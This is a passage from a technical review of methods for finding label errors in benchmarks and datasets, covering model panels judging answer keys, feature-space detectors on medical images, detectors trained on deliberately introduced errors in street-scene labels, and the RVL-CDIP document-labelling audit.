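For each question, GPT-5.4 read up to three arguments for the key and up to three for the most popular alternative, all written by models that had answered the question. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but when Land and Bikel removed it from the panel and fitted everything again, the ranking hardly changed, and GPT-5.4 still judged 98 of the top 100 keys to be wrong.

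This shows that GPT-5.4's own answers did not determine the ranking. But strong models tend to make the same mistakes, and a question gets a high score when strong models disagree with its key. If they mistakenly reject a correct key, GPT-5.4 may make the same mistake and count the key as an error found. A wrong key that both the panel and GPT-5.4 accept isn't counted as missed. The reported precision and the estimate that the method found more than half of the problems may therefore both be too high.

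Land and Bikel read every question with a score above 0.05 themselves, except those in GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 identified many real errors but sometimes judged the key correct when both answers were acceptable. The published precision figures are still based on GPT-5.4's verdicts.

GPQA questions are too specialised for non-experts to check, so Land and Bikel counted all of its keys as correct. This choice hardly affects the overall results, because only six of the 165 GPQA questions with fitted curves had a positive score, and only one was in the top 200. Land and Bikel treat all six as false alarms and suggest that weaker models guessed while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong option. But a wrong key would produce the same falling curve, so without a specialist's verdict, some of the six may be real errors.

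The evaluation also excludes 1,685 questions on which all the generative models (every model except the six reward models) gave the same answer. On 27 of these, that answer differed from the key. Land and Bikel read the 27 questions and judged that 22 had a wrong key and five were ambiguous. The score therefore doesn't rank some of the easiest errors to find, so a user should read such questions first. On the other 1,658, the models' answer matched the key, so any wrong keys there would go unnoticed.

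In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues used language models' results to flag suspicious questions, then had people check them. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' results correlated with their results on every other question, and averaged these correlations. A low or negative average means that models which get the question right tend to do poorly on the others. Human reviewers, including two doctors and a native Thai speaker, read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. The highest share of these questions found to have a real flaw in any one benchmark was 84%.

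Many of these flaws were not wrong keys. In one GSM8K question, for example, the grading software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". People who checked the first 100 GSM8K questions, unranked, found flaws in about 30, and more than 90% of those flaws were in the grading. High precision is easier to reach when flaws are this common. The study still supports the idea that unusual patterns of right and wrong answers can help reviewers find faulty questions.

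### How many models the method needs

Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with smaller panels, keeping the range of abilities about the same. The table shows how many of the top 100 questions had a wrong key according to GPT-5.4:

| Models in the panel | Forced-ceiling score | Disagreement among the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
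| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With seven models, the last column is disagreement among all of them, and it does better than the curves. This helps explain why Klie and colleagues got poor results when they tested the method of Rodriguez and colleagues with only four to seven models. Its F1 was 0.02 or lower on five of their nine datasets, although it reached 0.62 on one. It also tended to flag too many labels. They suspected the method needed more models, but it improved only slightly when they tried it on the separate predictions of a committee of random projections, and it still did worse than a vote.

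The models should be varied as well as numerous. Truong and colleagues found that precision rose as they included models from more organisations, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Land and Bikel avoided pairs of models whose right and wrong answers were very similar. The models they kept still share training data and methods, so the panel provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

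### Directing human reviewers in FOLIO and MALLS

When results from dozens of models aren't available, a single model can read each item and judge its label directly. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two datasets in which each English sentence is labelled with a formula in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every student attends a school". For example, MALLS contains the sentence "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", but its formula states the reverse, that every relaxing vacation includes both.

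Two reviewers with training in logic first checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS without seeing any model's answers. They found wrong formulas in 117 FOLIO entries (42.5%) and 42 MALLS entries (42%). They also marked 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries as ambiguous, and some of these had wrong formulas too.

The FOLIO figure is high partly because 73 of its entries are stories of about six sentences, and one mistake makes a whole story count as wrong. Brunello and colleagues estimate that if each wrong story contains only one wrong sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong.

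They then tested three language models on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy rose by 11 to 23 points on FOLIO and by 16 to 20 on MALLS. The errors had also hidden differences between the models. Google's Gemma 4 31B led GPT-4o-mini by only 2.5 points on the original FOLIO, but by 12.7 on the corrected version. Some of the gain may come from the corrected list of allowed symbols that the models also received, rather than from fairer scoring.

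To direct the review, a model checks each sentence against its formula and outputs "yes" if the formula is correct, "no" if it is wrong, or "?" if the judgment is uncertain or the sentence is ambiguous. For "no" and "?", the model also writes a new formula. People then review the entries in this order: unusable outputs, "?", "no" and finally "yes". Brunello and colleagues simulated a reviewer who corrects every error in the entries they read. With Gemma, 90% of the formulas were correct after the reviewer had read about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. To reach 90% by reading the original entries in random order, the reviewer would have to read 76% of either dataset.

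Much of this saving comes from the model's rewriting rather than the order of review. FOLIO starts with 57.5% of its formulas correct, so a reviewer who reads 20% of the entries can raise that to at most 77.5%. The rest of the improvement must come from the model's new formulas that nobody has checked. The review order may also work less well on other datasets, because the researchers chose it after seeing how accurate each group was on this one.

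Rewriting is riskier when most labels are already correct. On a third dataset, with 213 formulas that instructors had verified, the procedure introduced errors into up to 5% of the entries. If only 2% of a dataset's formulas were wrong to begin with, unchecked rewriting that introduced errors at that rate would add more errors than it removed.

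## Distance and outlier scores in feature space, tested on medical images

Before a neural network gives probabilities for the labels, it turns each item into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. In a typical image classifier, the last convolutional layer produces a thousand or more small maps, each showing where some visual pattern occurs. Averaging each map gives one number in the vector, and the final layer computes the label scores from these numbers. Training moves the vectors of items with the same label close together, so a detector can check a label using the position of the item's vector instead of the network's prediction.

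There are three common ways to do this:

- Class-mean distance averages the vectors of all items with the same given label and scores each item by its distance from that average.
- A neighbour vote finds the items closest to the one in question and flags its label if most of them have a different one.
- A likelihood ratio test fits a probability distribution to the vectors of each class. It then compares how likely the item's vector is under its given label and under another label.

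### Outliers and label errors

An item far from the rest of its class is an outlier, but its label may still be correct. Suppose the feature vector is a single number. Items of class A follow a normal distribution centred at 0, and items of class B follow one centred at 4, both with a variance of 1. For an item at position *x* with the label A, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of B is

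*x*²/2 − (*x* − 4)²/2 = 4*x* − 8

| Position of an item labelled A | Distance from the mean of A | Distance from the mean of B | Log ratio in favour of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −6 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| −4 | 4 | 8 | −24 |

The item at 3.5 is about 400 (*e*⁶) times as likely under B as under A, so its label is probably wrong. The item at −4 is far from both classes, but A is still a much better label for it than B. Yet class-mean distance ranks the item at −4 as more suspicious than the one at 3.5.

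In a medical dataset, the item at −4 could be a rare form of a disease or an image that doesn't belong, such as a knee in a collection of chest X-rays. Any of the available labels would be wrong for the knee, but the ratio test misses the error because it only compares those labels with each other.

Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, therefore use separate scores for the two problems. To find images that don't belong, they repeatedly merge the closest groups of images and look for those that join a larger group late. To find wrong labels, they compare an image's distance to the nearest image with another label, *d*(other), with its distance to the nearest image with the same label, *d*(same):

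score = *d*(other)² ÷ (*d*(same)² + *d*(other)²)

A low score suggests that the label may be wrong. If an image labelled benign is 0.4 from the nearest other benign image and 0.1 from the nearest malignant one, it scores 0.06. An unusual image, also labelled benign, that is 0.4 from the nearest benign image and 0.5 from the nearest malignant one scores 0.61, so it doesn't look mislabelled.

Finding wrong labels and finding images that don't belong may require different features. Gröger and colleagues added artificial faults to STL-10, a small set of photographs. With features learned from the much larger ImageNet, average precision was 0.70 for wrong labels but only 0.14 for images that didn't belong. With features learned from STL-10, it was 0.25 and 0.27. The researchers also warn that their method may flag images the user wants, such as those showing a rare disease, so a person should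 check flagged images before deleting any.

### Votes among neighbours

*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) uses features from a network that wasn't trained on the given labels and so can't have memorised the wrong ones, such as CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. The method flags an item's label if it differs from the most common label among the item's ten nearest neighbours. It repeats this 21 times with randomly altered versions of the images and keeps the flags that appear in more than half of the rounds.

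The method assumes that neighbours share a true label. It also assumes that errors occur among them independently and at the same rate. Suppose there are two classes, 30% of labels are flipped at random, and 11 neighbours vote. The vote is right if at least six of them have kept their correct label:

sum over *i* from 6 to 11 of C(11, *i*) × 0.7^*i* × 0.3^(11 − *i*) ≈ 0.92

Here C(11, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the 11 neighbours. The vote would catch 92% of the wrong labels and flag 8% of the correct ones, for a precision of about 83%. At lower noise rates, the vote would almost never be wrong.

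The calculation does not hold when errors cluster. If blurred images lie together in the feature space and 60% of them have the wrong label, a vote among 11 neighbours is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more neighbours makes the vote less accurate. The vote will fail in that region even if the overall noise rate is low.

The number of neighbours matters for another reason. Zhu and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct vote is at least the probability that an item and all its neighbours share a true class, multiplied by the probability that a majority of their labels are correct. A larger neighbourhood raises the second probability but lowers the first. With 40% of labels wrong, going from five neighbours to 20 raises the second from 0.54 to 0.83. If 80% of items share a class with all five of their nearest neighbours, using 20 neighbours gives a better guarantee only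 if at least 53% of items share a class with all 20.

In practice, the guarantee is pessimistic. With CLIP features, all the neighbours shared a class for only 64% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 20% in CIFAR-100, but detection still worked well because the vote only needs most of the neighbours to be of the right class. On errors by human annotators, the vote had an F1 of 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.70 and 0.68 for confident learning with the same features.

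A second version of the method ranks the items under each label by how strongly their neighbours support it, and flags as many as it estimates to be wrong. The estimate comes from *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), which needs only an item's two nearest neighbours to share its true class. Zhu and colleagues used this version to compare features from different sources, again on human errors:

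| Source of the features | F1 on CIFAR-10 | F1 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 images, without labels | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 images, without labels | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 images, with correct labels | 0.98 | 0.61 |

A real user could not get the result in the last row, because it requires already having the correct labels. The result shows that the vote itself is nearly perfect when the features separate the true classes. The same features did poorly on CIFAR-100, where they had to separate classes the network had never learned.

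### Adaptive Label Error Detection

Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, developed a likelihood ratio test for data with two classes and tried it on medical images. They start from a network trained on the dataset, including its wrong labels, and take the averaged feature maps just before the final layer. They argue that the final layer is more likely to memorise wrong labels, while these features still separate the true classes.

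These vectors are too noisy to compare directly by distance. If each has 1,000 independent features with a variance of 1, and the classes differ by 4 in just one of them, two items of the same class are typically 44.7 apart and two items of different classes 44.9 apart. Both distances vary randomly by about 1, so they barely distinguish the classes, although that one feature separates them clearly.

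The method therefore projects each vector onto the line that joins the two class means. It computes the means from the given labels, but random label errors do little harm. If 5% of the labels in each of two equally large classes are wrong, the means move closer together, from 4 apart to 3.6 in this example, but the line keeps its direction. Errors concentrated on a particular kind of image could tilt the line. By default, the method also records each vector's position along one random direction, in case the line misses something, which reduces each item to two numbers.

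Next, the method fits a two-dimensional normal distribution to each class. An ordinary fit would stretch to cover the mislabelled items, so the method uses the minimum covariance determinant, which fits the distribution to the most tightly packed subset of the items. It repeats the fit with ten different random directions and averages the likelihoods. It flags a label if the average likelihood under the other class is more than twice the average under the given class.

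A ratio of 2 is weak evidence when errors are rare. If 5% of the labels are wrong, an item with a ratio of 2 has only about a 10% chance of being mislabelled, and the ratio must reach 19 before the label is as likely to be wrong as right. In one test on chest X-rays, the choice of cutoff made little difference because few items had ratios between 2 and 50. Raising it from 2 to 50 lowered recall from 87% to 84% and raised precision from 84% to 87%.

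Giving each class its own spread also lets the test flag outliers. If the standard deviation of class B in the earlier example is 2 instead of 1, an item at −5 with the label A has a log ratio of 1.7 in favour of B. The method would flag it, even though it lies on the opposite side of A from B.

The researchers used four datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images for testing classifiers. The tasks were to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, cancer in breast ultrasound images, diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, and one of two cell types in blood samples. They flipped 5% of the labels at random and compared their method with cleanlab's standard version of confident learning and with a version that gets its probabilities from the nearest neighbours in feature space. The table gives recall, which the paper calls sensitivity, then precision. Each figure is the average of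 three runs with a network pre-trained on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Confident learning | Confident learning with features | Adaptive Label Error Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 42% / 94% | 53% / 80% | 85% / 84% |
| Breast ultrasound | 0% / 0% | 3% / 13% | 7% / 29% |
| Retina | 14% / 26% | 23% / 32% | 47% / 32% |
| Blood cells | 29% / 100% | 38% / 92% | 91% / 96% |

The new method found two to three times as many errors as standard confident learning on the X-rays and blood cells, while its precision was ten points lower on the X-rays and a few points lower on the blood cells. On the retina images, two thirds of the labels it flagged were correct. On the breast images, which have only 546 training items, it found about two of the roughly 27 flipped labels.

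The comparison may be unfair to confident learning. That method calls for out-of-sample probabilities, but Chaudhry and colleagues describe training a single network on each dataset and mention no cross-validation. They also note that the two methods often ranked labels about equally well, which means that much of the advantage comes from the cutoff. A user with time to read down a ranked list would gain less than the table suggests.

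Pre-training also mattered. When the researchers trained the same kind of network from scratch on the X-rays, their method's precision fell to 57%, with 90% recall. Confident learning had a higher F1, with 96% precision and 67% recall. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that features learned from small, noisy datasets are further from the normal distributions their method assumes.

The researchers also tested whether finding the errors improves a classifier. They flipped 10% of the labels in the chest X-rays, removed the images that each method flagged, and retrained the network. Over 50 runs, the number of mistakes on a clean test set fell by 33.8% with their method, 13.5% with the feature version of confident learning and 6.2% with the standard version. They removed the suspected images rather than relabeling them, although the abstract describes this as training on corrected data. The result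 comes from one dataset with randomly flipped labels.

### Flagged frames reviewed by doctors

In video capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a small camera that films the digestive tract. Werner, Oexle and colleagues searched these films for frames wrongly labelled as normal or abnormal in *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026). Their detector uses losses rather than distances in feature space. It fits bell curves to the losses, as DivideMix does, but adds a third between DivideMix's two for correct labels that are hard to learn.

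The researchers train the network three times and flip the labels where doing so would most reduce the estimated probability of an error. They then train three more times and remove the frames that still look most suspicious. The number of labels to flip and the number of frames to remove are settings of the method.

For a first test, they added errors to Kvasir-Capsule, which has 47,238 labelled frames. They put most of the errors on frames about which a network had been uncertain, where human mistakes are also more plausible. They describe noise rates from 1% to 20% and report detection results for three of them:

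| Injected noise | Wrong labels | Wrong labels flipped or removed | Correct frames removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 471 | 456 (97%) | 916 |
| 5% | 2,360 | 2,262 (96%) | 975 |
| 10% | 4,722 | 4,355 (92%) | 991 |

Recall was high throughout, but at 1% noise the method threw away two correct frames for every error it dealt with. Some of these frames may have been mislabelled in the original data, whose labels the test counts as correct.

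The second test was a search for existing label errors in Galar, a collection of 3.5 million frames. Three gastroenterologists reviewed 100 flagged frames from more than 50 videos, and a label counted as wrong if at least two of them rejected it. They found 78 wrong labels. An abnormality appeared in 49 of the 70 frames labelled normal, and 29 of the 30 frames labelled abnormal were normal.

This is better evidence than tests on artificially flipped labels, because the errors are real and specialists confirmed them. However, all three doctors co-wrote the study, and two had helped to create the dataset. The 100 frames they reviewed came from the 500 most suspicious ones, but the method changed or removed about 200,000, and its precision is probably lower further down the list. The doctors reviewed no unflagged frames, so the study gives no estimate of how many errors remain.

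Training on the filtered data raised the F1 for recognising abnormal frames from 0.54 to 0.72 on the original test set. In Werner and colleagues' plot of the network's features, most frames with flipped labels lay among frames of the other class or on the border between the two. A distance-based detector might therefore have flagged many of the same frames.

### Weak results on text

Klie and colleagues tested two feature-space scores, class-mean distance and neighbour entropy, on their nine text datasets, using vectors from general-purpose language models. Neighbour entropy measures how evenly the nearest neighbours are spread over different labels. The harmonic mean of average precision over the datasets was 0.08 for class-mean distance and 0.12 for neighbour entropy, compared with 0.41 for self-confidence. A random ranking would get about 0.05.

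Klie and colleagues blame the quality of the vectors and the tendency of distances in high-dimensional spaces to become almost equal, as in the example with 1,000 features. The design of the scores seems at least as important. Neighbour entropy does not measure whether an item's own label agrees with those of its neighbours. If a name labelled "person" has only neighbours labelled "location", the entropy is zero and the label looks safe, while a simple vote among the neighbours would flag it. The plain entropy of a network's predictions has the same weakness, as Li and colleagues found with medical images.

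Class-mean distance doesn't measure whether another label would fit better, which is the fault shown by the item at −4. It also relies on each class forming a single cluster. Football clubs, banks and ministries are all organisations, but they appear in very different sentences, so their average may not be close to any of them.

Results on the three datasets with randomly flipped labels support this explanation. Even on these easy errors, neighbour entropy had an average precision of only 0.11 to 0.21, and class-mean distance 0.08 to 0.14. Klie and colleagues mention an earlier study in which class-mean distance reached about 0.35 on real errors. The texts in that study were requests to a computer system, and many were paraphrases of each other, so the classes probably formed tighter clusters.

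Neighbour entropy's one strength was in finding the inconsistent labels in CoNLL-2003 that few methods found. It caught 14% of them, more than any other method. When annotators have labelled similar names differently, the neighbours have different labels and the entropy is high, even if a classifier has learned to expect the wrong label.

### Where the features come from

Features from a network trained on faulty labels become less useful for finding the errors as the network memorises those labels. In their audit of trained networks, Li and colleagues applied a vote of ten neighbours to CIFAR-10 with human labels, 39.4% of which were wrong. The vote differed from 45% of the labels after two epochs but only 9% after 40, because the network had by then moved most of the mislabelled images close to other images with the same label. On text, once the networks had trained long enough to fit the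 errors, the vote detected them with an average ROC AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance.

The argument that features resist memorisation better than predictions do applies less well to features from just before the final layer, which Adaptive Label Error Detection uses. Li and colleagues found that these changed more than features from earlier layers. Chaudhry and colleagues trained their pre-trained networks for at most 16 epochs and kept the version that did best on validation data, which probably prevented most of the memorisation. They did not determine which epoch and which layer would work best.

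Features learned without the given labels avoid this problem, but they may not capture the differences that determine the labels. Gröger and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a set of X-rays labelled by body part and in a set of photographs of skin conditions. Using features learned from each dataset without labels, they reached an average precision of 0.88 on the X-rays but only 0.14 on the skin photographs. The body part in an X-ray is obvious from the whole image, while a skin diagnosis may depend on a small detail.

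*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that general-purpose networks can lose the details of small lesions in chest X-rays altogether. If an X-ray with a small lesion has almost the same feature vector as a healthy one, neither its neighbours nor a likelihood ratio can show that the label "healthy" is wrong.

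## Training a detector on deliberate errors in street-scene labels

A photograph of a street has many labels, one for each car, pedestrian or traffic sign. In object detection, a label is a rectangular box and a class. In segmentation, it covers the object's exact pixels. Labeling can go wrong in four ways: an object may have no label, a label may mark something that isn't there, the box or outline may fit badly, or the class may be wrong.

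Self-confidence and the logit margin can check only the class. A pedestrian the annotators overlooked has no given label, so neither score can be computed. A detector has to compare the boxes in the dataset with those a network predicts and decide which ones mark the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a labelled box is 30 pixels wide and a predicted box of the same size is shifted 10 pixels to the right, they share 20 of the 40 columns they cover, which gives 0.5. Many studies require at least 0.5 for a match.

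### Adding up the losses of a box

*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) applies loss ranking to bounding boxes. It uses a two-stage network, in which the first stage proposes regions that may contain an object and the second adjusts each region's edges and predicts a class. Each stage has a classification loss and a box-position loss, and a box's score is the sum of all four.

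If the first stage gives a 95% probability of an object where the dataset has no label, the classification loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.0. With a label, it would be 0.05. An invented label raises the classification loss in both stages, a wrong class raises it in the second stage, and a badly placed box raises the position losses. The researchers also added every labelled box to the network's proposals, because the network might otherwise propose nothing near an invented label.

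They tested the score on driving photographs after changing 20% of the labels, split equally among the four kinds of error. At the best cutoff, F1 was 0.57 when the network was trained on the unaltered labels and 0.36 when its training labels also contained such errors, as they usually would in practice.

To find real errors, Schubert and colleagues looked at the 200 highest-ranked boxes in several datasets. In Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, only 11.5% of these boxes revealed an error. Many of the others were correctly labelled objects that the network had misclassified as background. When the researchers looked only for missing labels, by keeping boxes that hardly overlapped any labelled box, the share rose to 71.5%.

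Segmentation networks are uncertain about pixels along the border between any two segments, even where the labels are right. In *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (2022), Rottmann and Reese therefore measured uncertainty over each predicted segment as a whole and used it to judge whether segments that contradict the labels are correct.

### Learning from errors made on purpose

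Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, trained a network to find the errors itself. It needs examples of wrong labels in known places, so the researchers made them. Their program goes through the labelled objects in a dataset and introduces an error at each with a probability of 20%. It chooses among three kinds with equal probability:

- It deletes the label.
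- It changes the class to a random other one.
- It leaves the label alone and adds an invented one elsewhere, with a random shape and class.

Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, has 2,975 training images. The researchers made ten copies of this set, each with different random label errors, which gave the detector 194,635 errors to learn from.

The detector receives four stacked pictures: the photograph, a coloured map of the labels, a map of an existing segmentation network's predictions, and a map of where the labels and predictions differ. It outputs the outlines of suspected errors, each with a score. It is trained to find the errors the program introduced, but doesn't have to tell the three kinds apart.

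The researchers then introduced errors into images that the detector had not trained on. The table compares the detector with the baseline that had the highest F1 on each dataset. For Cityscapes and ADE20K, that baseline is the uncertainty method of Rottmann and Reese. For the other datasets, it is a simple list of confident predictions that match no label.

| Dataset | Content | Best baseline, precision / recall | Trained detector, precision / recall |
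|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Street scenes | 18% / 33% | 40% / 96% |
| ADE20K | Everyday scenes, 150 classes | 24% / 31% | 35% / 82% |
| LIVECell | Cells under a microscope | 48% / 34% | 87% / 73% |
| Pascal VOC | Everyday photographs | 38% / 52% | 42% / 85% |
| COCO | Everyday photographs | 63% / 44% | 51% / 76% |

The uncertainty method can't find invented labels, which make up more than a third of the errors in the Cityscapes test. It found about 54% of the rest, still far fewer than the trained detector. But the trained detector had learned from errors made by the same program as those in the test, an advantage Penquitt and colleagues acknowledge.

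Leaving out the photograph slightly improved the results, which suggests that the detector works mainly by comparing the two maps. When the researchers trained a version to name the kind of error, its precision was 85% for invented labels but only 33% for missing ones and 34% for wrong classes. The invented labels in Cityscapes are random polygons, and the detector may recognise them by their unnatural shape.

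### Simulated errors and real ones

The method works on a real dataset only if the simulated errors resemble the real ones. It also treats the original training labels as correct. If annotators overlooked a car, the detector is trained on that spot as an example without an error, so it learns not to flag such cases.

To test the detector on real errors, the researchers reviewed its suggestions and those of the uncertainty method on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They found 228 errors with the uncertainty method and another 231 with the detector, and released a revised version of the labels based on these 459.

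| Detector | Errors in Cityscapes | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 3,106 simulated | 2,975 | 4,423 | 40% | 96% |
| Trained detector | 459 real | 323 | 4,568 | 6.6% | 70% |
| Uncertainty method | 3,106 simulated | 1,029 | 4,640 | 18% | 33% |
| Uncertainty method | 459 real | 274 | 4,038 | 6.4% | 60% |

Precision fell mainly because there were far fewer real errors to find. Even if the detector had found 96% of these errors, its precision would have been only 9% with the same number of false alarms. Some of the false alarms may also be real errors that nobody had confirmed.

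The change in recall is better evidence that the simulation was unrealistic. The trained detector's lead over the uncertainty method shrank from 63 percentage points on simulated errors to 11 on real ones. Even the 70% recall is probably too high, since the list of real errors contains only those that one of the two methods suggested, and half of them are on it because of the trained detector.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examines real label errors in four datasets. Crowd workers drew new boxes, and at least 11 people chose the class of each box. The table gives the number of differences from the original labels. The numbers in brackets include only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class had a probability of at least 80%, based on the workers' answers.

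| Dataset | Missing boxes | Badly fitting boxes | Wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation images | 1,242 (483) | 1,255 (571) | 64 (42) |
| COCO, validation images | 16,219 (2,685) | 7,736 (3,497) | 254 (98) |
| KITTI, driving scenes | 22,710 (961) | 7,167 (2,174) | 1,026 (479) |
| Pascal VOC | 3,654 (761) | 2,210 (1,290) | 52 (25) |

Penquitt and colleagues call missing boxes the main source of label errors, which is true of COCO, KITTI and Pascal VOC if small and doubtful objects count. Among large, clear objects, however, badly fitting boxes outnumber missing ones in all four datasets. Many of the missing boxes also aren't errors under the datasets' original labeling rules. COCO allows a single box around a crowd, and KITTI has regions marked "don't care" where annotators did not have to label anything. Excluding those regions reduces the number of missing boxes in KITTI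 from 22,710 to 6,650.

The simulation's mixture of errors doesn't match any of these counts. The program made wrong classes as likely as missing labels, but wrong classes make up about 1% of the differences in COCO. It produced no badly fitting boxes. Invented labels, which the detector found most easily, also seem to be uncommon. Reviewers checked the original COCO boxes that had no counterpart among the new ones and rejected 1,020, or about 3% of the dataset's boxes.

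The new annotations also suggest that the revised Cityscapes labels are far from complete. On the same 500 images, the crowd workers' boxes differed from the original ones in 2,561 places, or 1,096 counting only large, clear objects. The comparison is rough because the revision covered segments in 19 classes and the new annotations covered boxes in eight.

### Plain confidence as a baseline

The 2026 project also used its new boxes to test existing label-error detectors on real errors. It did not test the detector trained on simulated errors. The method that did best overall simply takes the network's predictions that match no label and sorts them by confidence. On COCO, its F1 was 0.44, compared with 0.19 for loss inspection and 0.31 each for ObjectLab and MetaDetect. ObjectLab gives more weight to images whose labels look poor overall, and MetaDetect trains a second model to estimate whether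 each prediction is right.

Part of the gap arises because loss inspection can't use the stronger network that supplied the other methods' predictions. When all methods used the same weaker network, the confidence ranking's F1 fell to 0.25 on COCO, and on Pascal VOC it was 0.10, the same as loss inspection's. When only large, clear errors counted, MetaDetect did better than the confidence ranking on three of the four datasets.

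Penquitt and colleagues take these results as evidence of a gap between synthetic and real errors. But the confidence ranking had already beaten loss inspection on simulated errors in the 2025 tests, with an F1 of 0.51 against 0.26 on COCO. Schubert and colleagues had found loss inspection better, also on simulated errors, but their confidence baseline ranked all boxes, including those that agreed with a label. The choice of baseline therefore explains at least some of the apparent decline.

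### Deliberate errors in classification

*Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to datasets with one label per image. Its method, DynaCor, copies 10% of the images, alters the copies slightly, for example by mirroring them, and gives each copy a random label different from its original one. It then trains a classifier on the originals and copies together and records after every epoch whether the logit margin of each label is positive or negative.

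A dog labelled cat might have the record −, −, −, +, +, while a correctly labelled dog has −, +, +, +, +. A second, small network turns these records into vectors and sorts them into two clusters. The "wrong" cluster starts at the average of the deliberately mislabelled copies. DynaCor flags an original image if its record is closer to that cluster than to the other. The copies help the method learn which patterns over time indicate a wrong label, whereas the artificial class of Pleiss and colleagues supplies a cutoff for a fixed score.

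The copies have random errors, which Kim and colleagues expect to be easier to recognise than other kinds, so they train the second network to bring suspected errors among the originals closer to the errors among the copies. In nine tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using features from CLIP, DynaCor had an average F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the best competing method, a vote among neighbours. It did particularly well on errors that depended on the image. In the three tests with human errors, however, it beat the best competitor once and lost to it twice, each time by no more than one percentage point.

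### From flagged boxes to corrected labels

People still have to check what a detector flags. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of this checking in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. Their framework, Rechecked, sends suspicious boxes to crowd workers, who answer short questions such as whether the box contains a real human and what the person is doing. Eleven people answer each question, and if they disagree, more people answer it. The workers came from a provider in Ukraine and earned €4.50 an hour.

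The researchers tried it on 1,497 KITTI images with 896 labelled pedestrians. To find the errors, they first had the workers relabel every pedestrian. The original labels lacked 228 pedestrians and had badly fitting boxes for another 156. These figures exclude the "don't care" regions and people under 25 pixels tall. With other limits on size, certainty and region, the total number of errors ranges from 129 to 862.

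Workers spent an average of 104 seconds drawing each box and 125 seconds answering the questions about it. At their hourly rate, each box cost about 29 cents, not counting the removal of duplicates. A box proposed by a network doesn't have to be drawn, so checking it just as thoroughly costs about 16 cents.

The method saves work but misses errors. Of 330 missing or badly fitting labels for clearly recognisable pedestrians, the proposals covered at most 186 with one network and 260 with another. When smaller and less certain cases were included, up to 66% were missed. The networks rarely proposed boxes for small pedestrians because their training labels contained few of them, so the annotators' omissions made similar omissions harder to detect. Of the combinations of dedicated error detector and network, only MetaDetect with a network called YOLOX consistently scored the proposals better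 than the network's own confidence did.

A cheaper check, which asked 11 people only "Is the object a pedestrian?", took 38 seconds and cost about 5 cents per box, but it introduced several hundred new errors. Penquitt and colleagues found that such low-quality reviews added more errors than they removed.

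## Errors that recur in the same direction in a document benchmark

A classifier can learn wrong categories from its training labels, just as networks trained on the KITTI street scenes learned to overlook small pedestrians. The best-documented case involves RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers have used since 2015 to test programs that sort documents by type. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach had people check every label by hand, then measured how many of the wrong labels confident learning could find.

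### Two years of checking labels

The pages come from American tobacco companies, which had to release them during lawsuits. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as letter, memo, invoice or resume, and each label covers about 25,000 pages. The dataset originally came without definitions of these categories or information about who had assigned the labels. The available evidence suggests that staff at the library that hosted the documents assigned them.

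Larson and Leach therefore had to define each category before they could call any label wrong. They first read 1,000 training pages from each one. When the same kind of page appeared in two categories, they often assigned it to the one where it was more common. For example, bank cheques made up 8.8% of the pages labelled budget but only 3.8% of those labelled invoice, so they put cheques under budget.

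Seven student volunteers then checked the pages over about two years, in batches of 1,000 with the same label. They answered yes, no or unsure to whether each page fitted its category. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the reviewers' agreement was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The review found a problem with 10.5% of the labels. Larson and Leach divide these into three kinds:

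- Unknown (5.2% of all pages): the page fits none of the 16 categories.
- Wrong (3.8%): the page belongs in a different category.
- Mixed (1.5%): the page fits its own category and at least one other.

Mixed pages are ambiguous rather than mislabelled, so about 9% of the labels are errors in the strict sense. Another 1% remained unresolved after the review.

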